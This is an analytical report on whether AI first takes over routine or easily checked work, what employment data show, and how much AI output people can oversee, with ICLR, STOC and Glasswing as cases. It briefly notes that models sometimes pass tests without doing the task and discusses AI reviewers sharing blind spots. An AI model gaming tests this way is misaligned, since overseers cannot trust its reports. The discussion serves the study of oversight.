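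Anthropic also estimates how often Claude succeeds. In the November data, Claude succeeded at most tasks, but less often at those that would take a person longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company roughly halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after counting the failures. In February, people who had joined at least six months earlier had a success rate about five percentage points higher than newer users, or about three points higher when both did the same kinds of task.

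Claude judged from the transcript alone whether each conversation had succeeded, so code that looked right may have failed later. The success rate is thus another check made before the result is used, and it is least reliable where feedback is slow.

Anthropic also used success rates to estimate how much of each job Claude can do, giving more weight to important tasks and to those where it usually succeeds. Data entry keyers ranked near the top, but only 27% of them told Bick and colleagues that they used AI, so in this occupation at least, workers use AI far less than its abilities would allow.

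Anthropic's broader measure, observed exposure, is the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. In about half of all jobs, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. That is a low bar, since one firm's experiment can be enough for a task to count, and the measure doesn't count how many workers in the job use Claude for that task. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, who said that AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggested. Those users aren't typical, since 30% work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

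### Several steps, one check

So far we have considered each task separately, but at work one step leads to the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models what happens when people hand several consecutive steps to AI and check only the final result.

Suppose a monthly report has five steps that each take ten minutes by hand. Checking AI's work takes twelve minutes for one step, copying figures from paper, and four minutes for each of the others. A worker who decides step by step will copy the figures by hand, because checking them would take longer, and give AI the rest. The report then takes 26 minutes, ten for copying and 16 for checking, plus the time to redo any step that AI gets wrong. If the worker instead lets AI do all five steps and spends 15 minutes checking the finished report, the copying goes to AI too, even though the worker would not have handed it over as a separate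 step.

The saving depends on accuracy, because a mistake in any of the five steps can spoil the whole report. The table assumes that mistakes are independent, that the checks catch every one, and that the worker redoes the faulty step, or the whole report if the AI produced it in a single step.

| AI's accuracy on each step | Deciding step by step | Handing over all five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 26.8 minutes | 19.8 minutes |
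| 90% | 30.0 minutes | 35.5 minutes |

Small gains in accuracy can therefore lead people to hand over whole stretches of work. Whether they hand over a given step depends on the steps around it as well as on its own routineness or verifiability. A study that scores tasks one by one would count the copying as evidence against the view that people decide what to hand over by how much effort it takes them to check the work, even though that view would be right when applied to the whole report.

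Anthropic's June data show a similar pattern. When people write a blog post or article with Claude in a chat, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human request. The requests are similar, and the difference remains when the same class of model does the work, so the product seems to matter more than the model. People see and steer every draft in a chat, but in Claude Code they mostly see the final result.

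Anthropic rates how many decisions users leave to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and across all outputs Claude Code scores 0.37 points higher than chat. Users leave the most decisions to Claude when they ask for websites, games and presentations, and the fewest when they ask for calculations or translations. A calculation has one right answer and leaves nothing to decide, so its low score isn't evidence that people trust AI less with calculations. Nobody could write rules for designing a good website or presentation, but anyone can open one and look at it. This fits the view that people delegate tasks when a human can check the result quickly.

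People also hand over a chain of steps when they set up an agent. *Who Delegates to AI?* found that people build agents mostly where the index of training feasibility is high, which is some evidence that verifiability predicts automation. But the finding relies on agent instructions shared on GitHub, largely by programmers, and a shared file doesn't show that anyone runs it.

Routineness may matter here in a weaker form. To instruct an agent, someone has to put the procedure into words. The words can be much vaguer than a program because the model fills in the gaps, but a person who can't say at all how they do a task will struggle to write the instructions.

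### The case that neither property decides

A third view is that rules, liability, privacy, skill and habit determine what people hand over, and that the nature of the task matters much less. Bick and colleagues write the choice as a comparison. A worker uses AI for a task if:

gain from AI > barrier for the task + barrier for the worker + other differences

The barrier might come from the task, such as a ban on putting patients' records into a chatbot, or from a worker who has never learned to use one. Routineness and verifiability could affect the gain from using AI, but even a large gain won't lead people to use it if the barriers are larger.

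The best evidence for this view is how much people who do the same work differ in their use of AI. The task itself explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%. Adding a separate term for each worker, which captures how inclined that person is to use AI for anything, raises it to 44%. Since a task is equally routine whoever does it, routineness can't explain why one analyst uses AI for a report and another doesn't.

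The 11% figure understates how much tasks matter, because yes-or-no decisions are hard to predict. Suppose that for half of all tasks, 40% of workers use AI, and for the other half, 10% do. A trait that sorted the tasks perfectly into these halves would explain only 12% of the variation in workers' decisions, even though it made use four times as likely. The worker's share also includes the effect of the employer's rules, which are the same for all of a worker's tasks. A task's routineness doesn't depend on the worker, but the time needed to check AI's work does, because experts spot mistakes faster. Some of what looks like personal inclination may therefore be skill at checking.

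Habit also seems to matter. Among people who use AI at work, those who had already started six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks. People are also more likely to use AI for a task if many workers use it for the kinds of tasks that make up the rest of their job. When use for those other tasks is ten points higher, use for the task itself is five to seven points higher. Bick and colleagues think that people learn on one task and carry the skill to others. They have to assume that enthusiasts within an occupation don't seek out the tasks where AI is most useful. They can also make this comparison only within broad groups of occupations, because people in the same detailed occupation do nearly the same tasks.

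European and Danish studies suggest that workplace conditions also affect AI use. In a Danish survey of highly exposed occupations that Henseke reviews, people who didn't use AI most often said they needed training, and employers' restrictions were another leading reason. Employers who encouraged AI raised its use substantially. In the European data, exposure was more likely to lead to use among graduates and among employees with a say in their organisation's decisions. Control over one's own methods and pace mattered much less once these two factors were held fixed, which qualifies Bick and colleagues' suggestion that autonomy explains the high use among chief executives and scientists.

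Comparing tasks with the same exposure score gives a closer look at the barriers. The score predicts that 27.8% of workers will use AI for each task in the table.

| Task | Workers who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Developing business or marketing plans | 52% |
| Researching laws and precedents | 50% |
| Evaluating whether a project is feasible | 50% |
| Preparing health or medical documents | 15% |
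| Ordering medical tests or procedures | 14% |
| Helping others to get access to services | 12% |
| Estimating project or operating costs | 11% |

The medical tasks fit the third view well. A medical document is written from records, much like a research report, but it contains private information and a mistake could harm a patient. If verifiability decided what people hand over, they would hand over medical documents more readily than marketing plans, because someone could check a medical document against the records, while a marketing plan may not prove good or bad for a year.

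Other rows fit less well. Lawyers have strict duties of confidentiality and can be liable for bad advice, yet half of the people who do legal research use AI for it. Estimating costs has no obvious legal barrier and is close to evaluating feasibility, but people use AI for it about a fifth as often. Bick and colleagues offer privacy, liability and autonomy as likely explanations for such gaps, but they didn't measure any of these. Some of the contrast is also due to chance, because the table comes from the largest gaps.

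A rule against using AI can also be a response to the difficulty of checking its work. A hospital might bar AI from writing discharge letters because patients' data would leave the building, or because a tired doctor wouldn't notice a wrong dose. Only the second reason is about checking. Liability is partly related to verifiability, because under Huang and colleagues' criterion for when to delegate, costlier errors increase the value of careful checking.

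Installing an approved tool that kept all data on the hospital's own computers would help separate the two reasons, because it would remove the privacy obstacle but leave the letters just as hard to check. A jump in use would show that privacy had held doctors back. If doctors still wrote the letters themselves, the likelier reasons would be the difficulty of checking or habit, and a comparison with doctors who already used AI elsewhere could help rule out habit.

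Barriers to using AI can also fall without a rule change. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Reorganising takes time, and firms will presumably start where the gain is largest, so the nature of the task may matter more as AI becomes common in offices.

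Anthropic has gone further than most companies in handing work to AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they have turned instead to building tools that show what the agents are doing. A firm that makes AI has few of the usual barriers of skill, habit or permission, and people's attention limits its use of agents.

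## What employment data can and cannot show

Employment is a weak test of whether AI takes over routine tasks first or easily checked ones first. One might expect jobs made up mostly of those tasks to shrink, but AI can take over much of a job without reducing the number of people who do it, and firms may take years to adjust.

### Demand and delay

Suppose a firm employs 100 people to write 1,000 reports a month, and AI cuts the time per report by 40%. If customers still buy 1,000 reports, the firm needs only 60 people. But if the reports become cheaper, customers may buy more. At about 1,670 reports a month the firm needs all 100 people again, and at 2,000 it needs 120. AI does the same share of the work in each case. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French finance ministry, describes these opposing effects and calls their net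 effect on total employment still uncertain.

A firm that needs fewer people can hire fewer instead of laying anyone off. Suppose it has 1,000 staff, 80 of them aged 22 to 25, and normally replaces the 100 people who leave each year. If it hires 25 fewer people, all in that age group, its total staff falls by 2.5% but the youngest group falls by 31%. Data on young workers should therefore show an effect long before national totals do.

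The largest effects may also be yet to come. A Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026 found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI (Genre and Parpais). Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

### Producing work and judging it

Gan compared jobs by whether workers mostly produce results or mostly judge them, using language-model scores for 19,265 O*NET task statements. The scores run from 0 (pure judging) to 100 (pure producing), and four people had tested them on a sample of tasks. Drafting, calculating and building count as producing, while reviewing, diagnosing and approving count as judging.

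Gan kept this score separate from routineness. For example, complex surgery is non-routine producing, and comparing a document with a fixed standard is routine judging. Among white-collar jobs, the share of producing correlates with routineness at 0.43, so each accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

Producing and judging describe what the worker does, whereas verifiability describes how hard it is to tell whether the result is right. Producing tasks and judging tasks can each be easy or hard to verify.

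| | Result is cheap to check | Result is costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Producing | Writing code that has good tests | Drafting a ten-year business strategy |
| Judging | Matching an invoice to an order | Deciding whether to insure an unusual risk |

Routineness and verifiability are related because judging is a form of checking. When a program can check results, a firm needs fewer people to judge them, so jobs that involve a lot of judging are probably more common where work is hard to verify.

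Gan's model predicts that AI will reduce the need for labour most in jobs with a lot of producing, because people will keep responsibility for some of the judging. Suppose half of all judging needs a person. In a job that is 60% producing, people then spend 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75% of their remaining effort on producing. If AI cuts human producing by 10%, that job needs 7.5% less labour, compared with 5.7% less for a job that is 40% producing. The model would treat tested code and business strategy alike if AI could produce both equally well, whereas the verifiability account predicts that AI will take over the code first. Gan's score therefore can't be used as a measure of verifiability.

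### A gap that began before ChatGPT

Gan compared the scores with US government estimates of employment in 323 groups of white-collar occupations. The table shows how much more slowly employment grew each year, in percentage points, in jobs that scored ten points higher on producing or on exposure to AI (Eloundou and colleagues' measure). Each figure controls for the other score and for routineness.

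| Period | Ten points more producing | Ten points more exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–16 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 2016–19 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 2019–22 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2022–25 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Jobs that involve more producing were already falling behind ten years before ChatGPT, and Gan found no clear change after 2022. However, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.9 points or more, which is almost as large as the gap itself. The gap for exposed jobs was wider after 2022 than in the pandemic years, but not clearly wider than in 2016–19.

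Between 2019 and 2025, employment grew about 7% less in jobs with ten points more producing, after Gan controlled for routineness, AI capability and sensitivity to interest rates. Most of this difference is between families of occupations, such as office support and management. Within the same family, the difference was about 1.4%, which could be chance. Growing demand for healthcare and education, where people do more judging, could explain the pattern without AI.

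Between 2019 and 2025, employment also grew about 5% less in jobs one standard deviation more routine than average. However, when Gan split the years and held the other scores fixed, routineness made a clear difference only between 2022 and 2024. That timing is consistent with AI playing a role, but the gap did not last into 2024–25, when AI was more capable and more widely used.

Gan also grouped 364 occupations by how much people use Claude for their tasks. The table gives each group's average change in employment from 2022 to 2025.

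| | Less Claude use | More Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Less producing | +6.9% | +3.7% |
| More producing | +3.4% | −4.6% |

If the two differences added up, the bottom right group would have grown by 0.2%. It did about five percentage points worse, though chance could explain the difference. Thirty of the 85 occupations in that group are office support jobs, for which routineness and verifiability lead to the same prediction. The records of Claude use begin in December 2024, so they can't show that use came before the losses.

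Comparing the same occupation in different industries removes differences between job families. From 2022 to 2025, jobs that involve more producing did worse in sectors where more firms had used AI in 2017. But Gan found a similarly sized, though less certain, gap in 2016–19. Sectors that used AI early had also adopted more software of every kind, so AI may not have caused either gap.

### Workers aged 22 to 25

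The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and extends to June 2026.

The study found no evidence of widespread job losses. But from November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly diverged.

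The losses were greatest in occupations where people use AI for automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations and included automation, augmentation and overall use in the same regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10% less in occupations with one standard deviation more automation, while augmentation had no clear association with employment growth. The automation gap was about 4% for workers aged 26 to 30 and smaller for older groups. For workers in their forties, more augmentation was associated with about 2% more growth. Rising interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

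However, the classification shows how people use Claude, not why they hand a task over. A firm might automate answers to customers because staff already follow a script, or because customers soon complain about bad answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners. Their explanation fits both accounts, since "checkable" matches verifiability and "process-intensive" is close to routineness.

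When robustness checks left out computer occupations, the gap for young workers barely changed. If machine-checkability were the main cause of the gap, removing programmers, whose work has some of the best automatic tests, should have narrowed it. This is only weak evidence against the verifiability account, because many of the remaining jobs, such as bookkeeping, are also fairly easy to check.

AI may not have caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute that it did, pointing out that exposed occupations are concentrated in sectors sensitive to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. The table shows how estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 change when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for other causes. Each figure compares employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

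| Allowing for | Gap in growth, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (could be chance) |

Controlling for interest rates changes the estimated effect of AI little, though the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and may not suit office work. Controlling for education reduces the estimate much more. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, this control hides part of AI's effect. If graduates had a hard time for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth.

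The history of exposed jobs also complicates the comparison. Early in the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It then fell by about 30 points. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level. It kept falling after interest rates had come down.

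In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. In the payroll records, it was 13 points over the same years. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the national gap may well be smaller than 19%.

### Routine desk jobs and their earlier trends

Jeong used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate, to examine whether routineness or exposure better describes what happened to employment after 2023. Jeong estimated each occupation's employment trend from 2003 to 2022, extended it to April 2026 and compared actual employment with it, then tested whether the difference was larger in more routine or more exposed jobs.

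| | More routine jobs | More exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly mental work | Did better than their trend | Did worse than their trend |
| Mostly manual work | Did worse than their trend | No clear difference |

Among mostly mental jobs, an occupation scoring 1 for routineness had about 100,000 to 150,000 more workers relative to its trend by 2025–26 than one scoring 0. Among mostly manual jobs, the occupation scoring 1 had about 250,000 to 350,000 fewer. Jeong attributes the manual losses to robots and older software, which is reasonable because language models can do little manual work.

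The result for mental jobs can be reconciled with Gan's finding that routine white-collar jobs grew more slowly. Suppose an office occupation falls steadily from 100 workers to 60 over twenty years, and three years later has 57. Its trend predicted 54, so Jeong's method counts it as doing better than expected even though it shrank. Routine desk jobs may therefore still be declining, but more slowly than before AI spread. If routineness determined which desk jobs AI replaced, their decline should have sped up.

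This is only mild evidence against the routineness account of jobs, for two reasons. First, Jeong has to assume that twenty-year trends would have continued, and a long decline may slow because the remaining clerks do work that software could never do. Second, Jeong's language models gave high routineness scores to tasks that existing technology can do unaided. This means that the score measures more than routineness, although, if anything, it makes the better performance of these jobs more surprising.

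### France and Canada

In France, young people are also finding fewer openings, though total employment has hardly changed. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that use AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms. This fits the example of the firm that hires 25 fewer beginners.

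Total Canadian employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in less exposed ones, though more slowly for younger and less educated employees. Banque du Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* reports little evidence of a large effect from AI, but some signs that certain people find it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

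Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), writing for the French statistics office, report that employment in the activities most exposed to AI, notably programming, has begun to fall over the past two years in both France and the United States. The value added by these activities has risen over the same period. A slump in demand would normally reduce both, so AI is a plausible cause. Programming is non-routine and unusually easy to check, so this decline is the best employment evidence that verifiability predicts automation. But programmers also use AI more than almost anyone, so the fall in one industry can't show that easy checking caused it.

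### Data that would separate the accounts

None of these studies includes a verifiability score in its employment comparison. Gan includes routineness, AI capability and exposure, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank jobs by exposure and by how people use Claude. Researchers could now add Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's task-level verification scores to payroll records, but AI's effect would still be hard to separate from the effects of other differences between occupations.

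Gan lists what a better study would need, including records of which firms adopted AI and when, whom they hired, how they assigned tasks and how much they produced. Researchers could use those records to study jobs for which routineness and verifiability predict different outcomes, such as handling messy insurance claims (routine but hard to check) and designing electronic circuits (non-routine but checkable in a simulator). At firms that adopt AI, hours per claim should fall first if routineness determines which work AI takes over, and hours per circuit should fall first if verifiability does.

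Hours per claim or circuit are a better measure of automation than the number of employees. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to design a circuit and customers order twice as many. The firm keeps the same number of engineers, so its payroll records show no change, even though AI has taken over half the work on each circuit.

Firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster or cutting costs, so simply comparing them with other firms could mislead. It would help if a large firm introduced the same tools in its offices at different times, in random order. The offices still waiting would show what would have happened to hours and hiring without AI.

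## What each view implies for the capacity to oversee AI

Oversight capacity is the amount of AI output that people and their tools can check to a stated standard in a given time. It depends heavily on which work AI takes over. In 25 hours, an accountant can vouch for 10,000 similar invoices but may not be able to fully assess a single business plan.

### Sampling repetitive work

The routine account expects AI to take over tasks such as invoice processing first. These tasks are usually repetitive, so people can check a random sample. Suppose an AI system has processed 10,000 similar invoices, and an accountant checks 300 at random and finds no errors. If 1% of the invoices were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the accountant can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n random checks without an error give 95% confidence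 that the rate is below about 3/n.

At five minutes per invoice, checking the sample takes 25 hours, while checking every invoice would take more than 800. The 1% limit hardly depends on the total number of invoices, so the same 25 hours would be enough for a million, and oversight takes less time per invoice as volume grows.

An error rate of just under 1% still means almost 100 wrong invoices, and the sample doesn't show which ones they are. That may be acceptable if each mistake costs $20 to fix, but not if one of them could send a large payment to the wrong account. To show that fewer than one invoice in 10,000 is wrong, the accountant would need about 30,000 clean checks. An accountant who misses half the errors can conclude from 300 clean checks only that the rate is below about 2%.

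An accountant can check invoice processing by sampling because the invoices are alike, whether or not anyone can state the rules for processing them. Rules help by giving the accountant a standard to check against. When a firm applies a tax provision once in a decade, there is nothing to sample, but a second accountant can still go through the rule step by step. A merger agreement has no similar cases to sample and no set of rules to check it against, so an expert has to read all of it.

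A sample also goes out of date. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout in March, 5% of invoices may arrive in the new layout, and the AI may misread half of them. That would raise the overall error rate by 2.5 percentage points, which 300 checks that found no errors in January could not reveal. A firm that checks ten random invoices every day has about a 22% chance of finding one of the new errors on the first day and a 72% chance within five days. If it checks ten invoices in the new layout instead, it will almost certainly find an error on the first day. An update to the AI model can also make a sample out of date, because the new version may fail on different invoices even if it is better on average.

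### When programs do the checking

If AI automates machine-checkable tasks first, its early work is easy to oversee because a program can check every result instead of a sample. A proof checker, for example, needs no extra staff when the number of proofs rises tenfold.

People still have to review whatever a program can't check, and that work can grow. Suppose a software team reviews 100 changes a week, spending 10 minutes checking each one for errors and 20 minutes deciding whether it suits the product, for a total of 50 hours. If automatic tests take over the error checking, the total falls to about 33 hours. But if AI agents then produce 200 changes a week, it rises to about 67. The work left to people is also the hardest part, and they have to check the tests as well, because models sometimes pass them without doing the task.

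Early success may also lead people to trust AI too much later. A firm whose agents have written tested code for two years knows how often that code fails, but it knows much less about how well the same agents would choose a pension fund's investments, where no test would catch their mistakes.

### When output outruns review

The third possibility is that AI takes over work that nobody can check cheaply, which Catalini and colleagues call the Runaway Risk Zone. Gan gives a formula for how much of the output people and programs can still check:

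checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G)

Here m is the share of the checking that programs can do, G is the number of results, κ is the human effort each result needs, and V is the human effort available for checking. The checked share can't go above 100%. In Gan's example, programs do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If output doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, they have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. The number of unchecked results triples, from 40 out of 100 to 120 out of 200.

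The table applies the formula to other cases, again starting with people who have time for half of what programs leave.

| Share that programs can check | Today | Output doubles | Output quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The formula assumes that cheaper production leads to more output, which won't always happen. For example, a firm that needs one annual report will still need only one. The formula also measures how much work gets checked but not how many errors get through. A team that checks the riskiest quarter of its output may let fewer errors through than one that checks a random half. Gan points out that the occupational data can't test this part of the model, and turns to scientific publishing, where both the output and the checking are on record.

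### Reviewers at scientific conferences

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers submit papers, and other researchers review them without pay. Gan compiled its public records.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 1,565 | 19,474 |
| Reviews written | 4,764 | 75,859 |
| Reviews per paper | 3.0 | 3.9 |
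| Average words per review | 404 | 439 |
| Reviewers' average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.77 | 3.62 |

Reviewing kept pace with submissions up to 2026, partly because ICLR began requiring in 2025 that every paper have an author registered as a reviewer. There are mild signs of strain. Reviews have become shorter since 2022, when they averaged 507 words, and reviewers have become less confident. But most of the fall in confidence had happened by 2023, which is probably too early for AI-written papers to be the main cause.

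The 2027 ICLR conference is a much harder test of reviewing capacity. It received about 60,000 submissions, more than all earlier ICLR conferences combined, according to a post shared by the researcher Hiemstra (2026). In its retrospective on the previous round, ICLR (2026) counted 18,054 reviewers, who wrote about 4.2 reviews each. At that rate, four reviews for each of 60,000 papers would take about 57,000 reviewers.

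Many of the new papers come from authors who don't review. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author among its reviewers, and it expects a much higher share for 2027. The 2026 submissions without a reviewing author that went to full review were accepted about half as often as the rest, so they took more reviewing time per accepted paper.

A conference can recruit more reviewers, at least for a while. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the reviewing and are already overburdened.

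The number of reviews also overstates how much checking people do. *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports on an analysis that judged 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews, about 16,000, to be entirely AI-generated. Detection software makes mistakes, but a similar test labelled nearly all the 2022 reviews as human-written, so false positives are unlikely to explain most of the 21%.

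### Theory papers and the new rules

Papers at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) consist mostly of mathematical proofs, the kind of work in which AI has improved fastest and which a program could in principle check. But most of these proofs are written in ordinary mathematical language, and no program can decide whether a theorem deserves a place at the conference.

STOC received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. In explaining its rules for 2027, it reported that submissions to two related conferences had risen by 50% and 66%, and predicted that it would receive 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the new rules, its list of submissions has 1,665 entries.

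Besides volume, the organisers are concerned that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. Authors may now submit at most five papers each. Their names and papers are public, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality. Everyone may use AI but should disclose how.

Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it. Reviewers don't have to watch, but STOC's instructions let them reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching every video once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Most of the work falls on authors, since someone with five AI-written papers has to learn all five well enough to present them. A good talk is evidence that the author understands the proof, but it doesn't show that the proof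 is right.

According to the *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* blog, an editor at the journal invited authors to discuss ten papers they had submitted, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. The editors were already planning to reject those ten papers without review, so the result is weak evidence about typical authors. The journal has also introduced annual limits on submissions per author.

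### Code review and software flaws

Companies that use AI to write code face a similar problem, because more code takes longer to review unless programs do the checking. Reliability matters as much as volume. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. Liang calculates that, to keep at least an 80% chance that everything since the last check is right, a person has to check the work every 22 steps if the agent is 99% reliable and every 223 steps if it is 99.9% reliable. If agents make a tenth as many mistakes per step and write ten times as much code, the number of checks stays about the same, although each check covers more code and may take longer. If output grows faster than reliability, reviewers fall behind, as Anthropic's non-technical employees seem to have done with the code their agents write.

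There are better figures for finding security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives software companies and security researchers its strongest models for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic benchmark, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

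Repairs have been far slower. Anthropic publishes a ledger of some of the flaws. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, compares the ledger's entries at two dates.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
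| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Models found 11,813 more possible flaws between the two reviews, and the ledger gained 15 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws that had no recorded fix to the people who maintain each piece of software. The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of the possible flaws the models found and 4% of the flaws in the ledger that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn.

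Human checking is one bottleneck. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had looked at 6,376 of the possible flaws by 2 November, up from 5,008 in late August. Over roughly the same weeks, the models found about nine new ones for each one reviewed. At that pace of review, clearing the existing backlog would take more than four years, even if the models found no more. Anthropic describes the work as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to confirm the findings.

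Part of the checking has moved to software maintainers. Poireault reports that Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all of them, and launched a tool that lets maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 of 45 reports. He rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws, leaving nine undecided, according to VulnCheck.

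That is a poor result compared with the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's dashboard lists as valid. But curl is only one project, and its maintainer's verdicts may not be typical. The 94.2% is also uncertain. Between August and November, confirmed flaws rose by 1,433 but reviewed findings rose by only 1,368, so Anthropic must have revised some earlier verdicts or changed how it counts.

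The ledger probably understates how many flaws people have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that it covers only open-source software, so partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without appearing in it. VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. After someone confirms a flaw, a maintainer still has to write, test and release a fix, so faster checking would remove only part of the backlog.

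### Who will check the work in thirty years

People learn to judge work partly by doing it. A junior auditor who has reconciled a thousand accounts recognises an odd one. If AI does the reconciling, the firm may save money but later have fewer good auditors. This problem arises whether AI automates routine work or machine-checkable work, because beginners do a lot of both.

Gan describes the number of experienced checkers with a simple equation:

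checkers next year = (1 − δ) × checkers this year + μ × juniors hired L years ago

δ is the share of checkers who leave each year, μ is the share of juniors who eventually become checkers, and L is the number of years it takes them. Imagine a profession with 1,000 experienced checkers, of whom 3.3% leave each year while 33 juniors take their places. If firms halve their junior hiring today and training takes ten years, nothing happens to the number of checkers for ten years. Then it starts to fall towards 500. It reaches 750 about 21 years later, or 31 years from now.

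People who do become checkers may also be worse at checking, because they had less practice. Gan separates this loss of skill from the fall in the number of experts. Almost any model predicts fewer experts when firms hire fewer beginners, but each expert becomes less skilled only if people learn judgment by producing work themselves. Catalini and colleagues add that experts may weaken their own position by writing down what they know, because firms can use the records to train AI.

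There is evidence only for the first step. Gan cites a study of résumés from about 65 million American workers, which found that junior employment at firms that advertised for people to bring in generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters. These firms hired fewer juniors, and their senior employment didn't change. Gan also cites a study that found that much of the apparent effect of AI on hiring disappears once researchers allow for remote work. Nobody can test the later steps yet, because the juniors that firms didn't hire in 2023 would not have been senior by now. Thirty years is also much too far ahead to forecast which of AI's work people will still need to check.

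The loss may be avoidable. Wu proposes supervised apprenticeships in checking and simulated practice. A trainee could look for planted mistakes in AI-written accounts and see many more in a month than in an ordinary job. It is an open question whether this teaches judgment as well as doing the accounts does.

### AI that checks AI

The cheapest way to check more output is to use AI. An AI reviewer can read every paper or code change, which raises m in Gan's formula. But Catalini and colleagues warn of false confidence, because a firm may not be able to tell whether its checkers share blind spots.

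Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are wrong, and one AI checker misses ten of them. A second checker whose mistakes are independent would miss one of those ten, while a closely related model might miss eight. If the checkers approve every correct result, the firm sees 901 approved results with the independent checker and 908 with the related one. The totals are almost the same, but the 908 include eight errors and the 901 include one.

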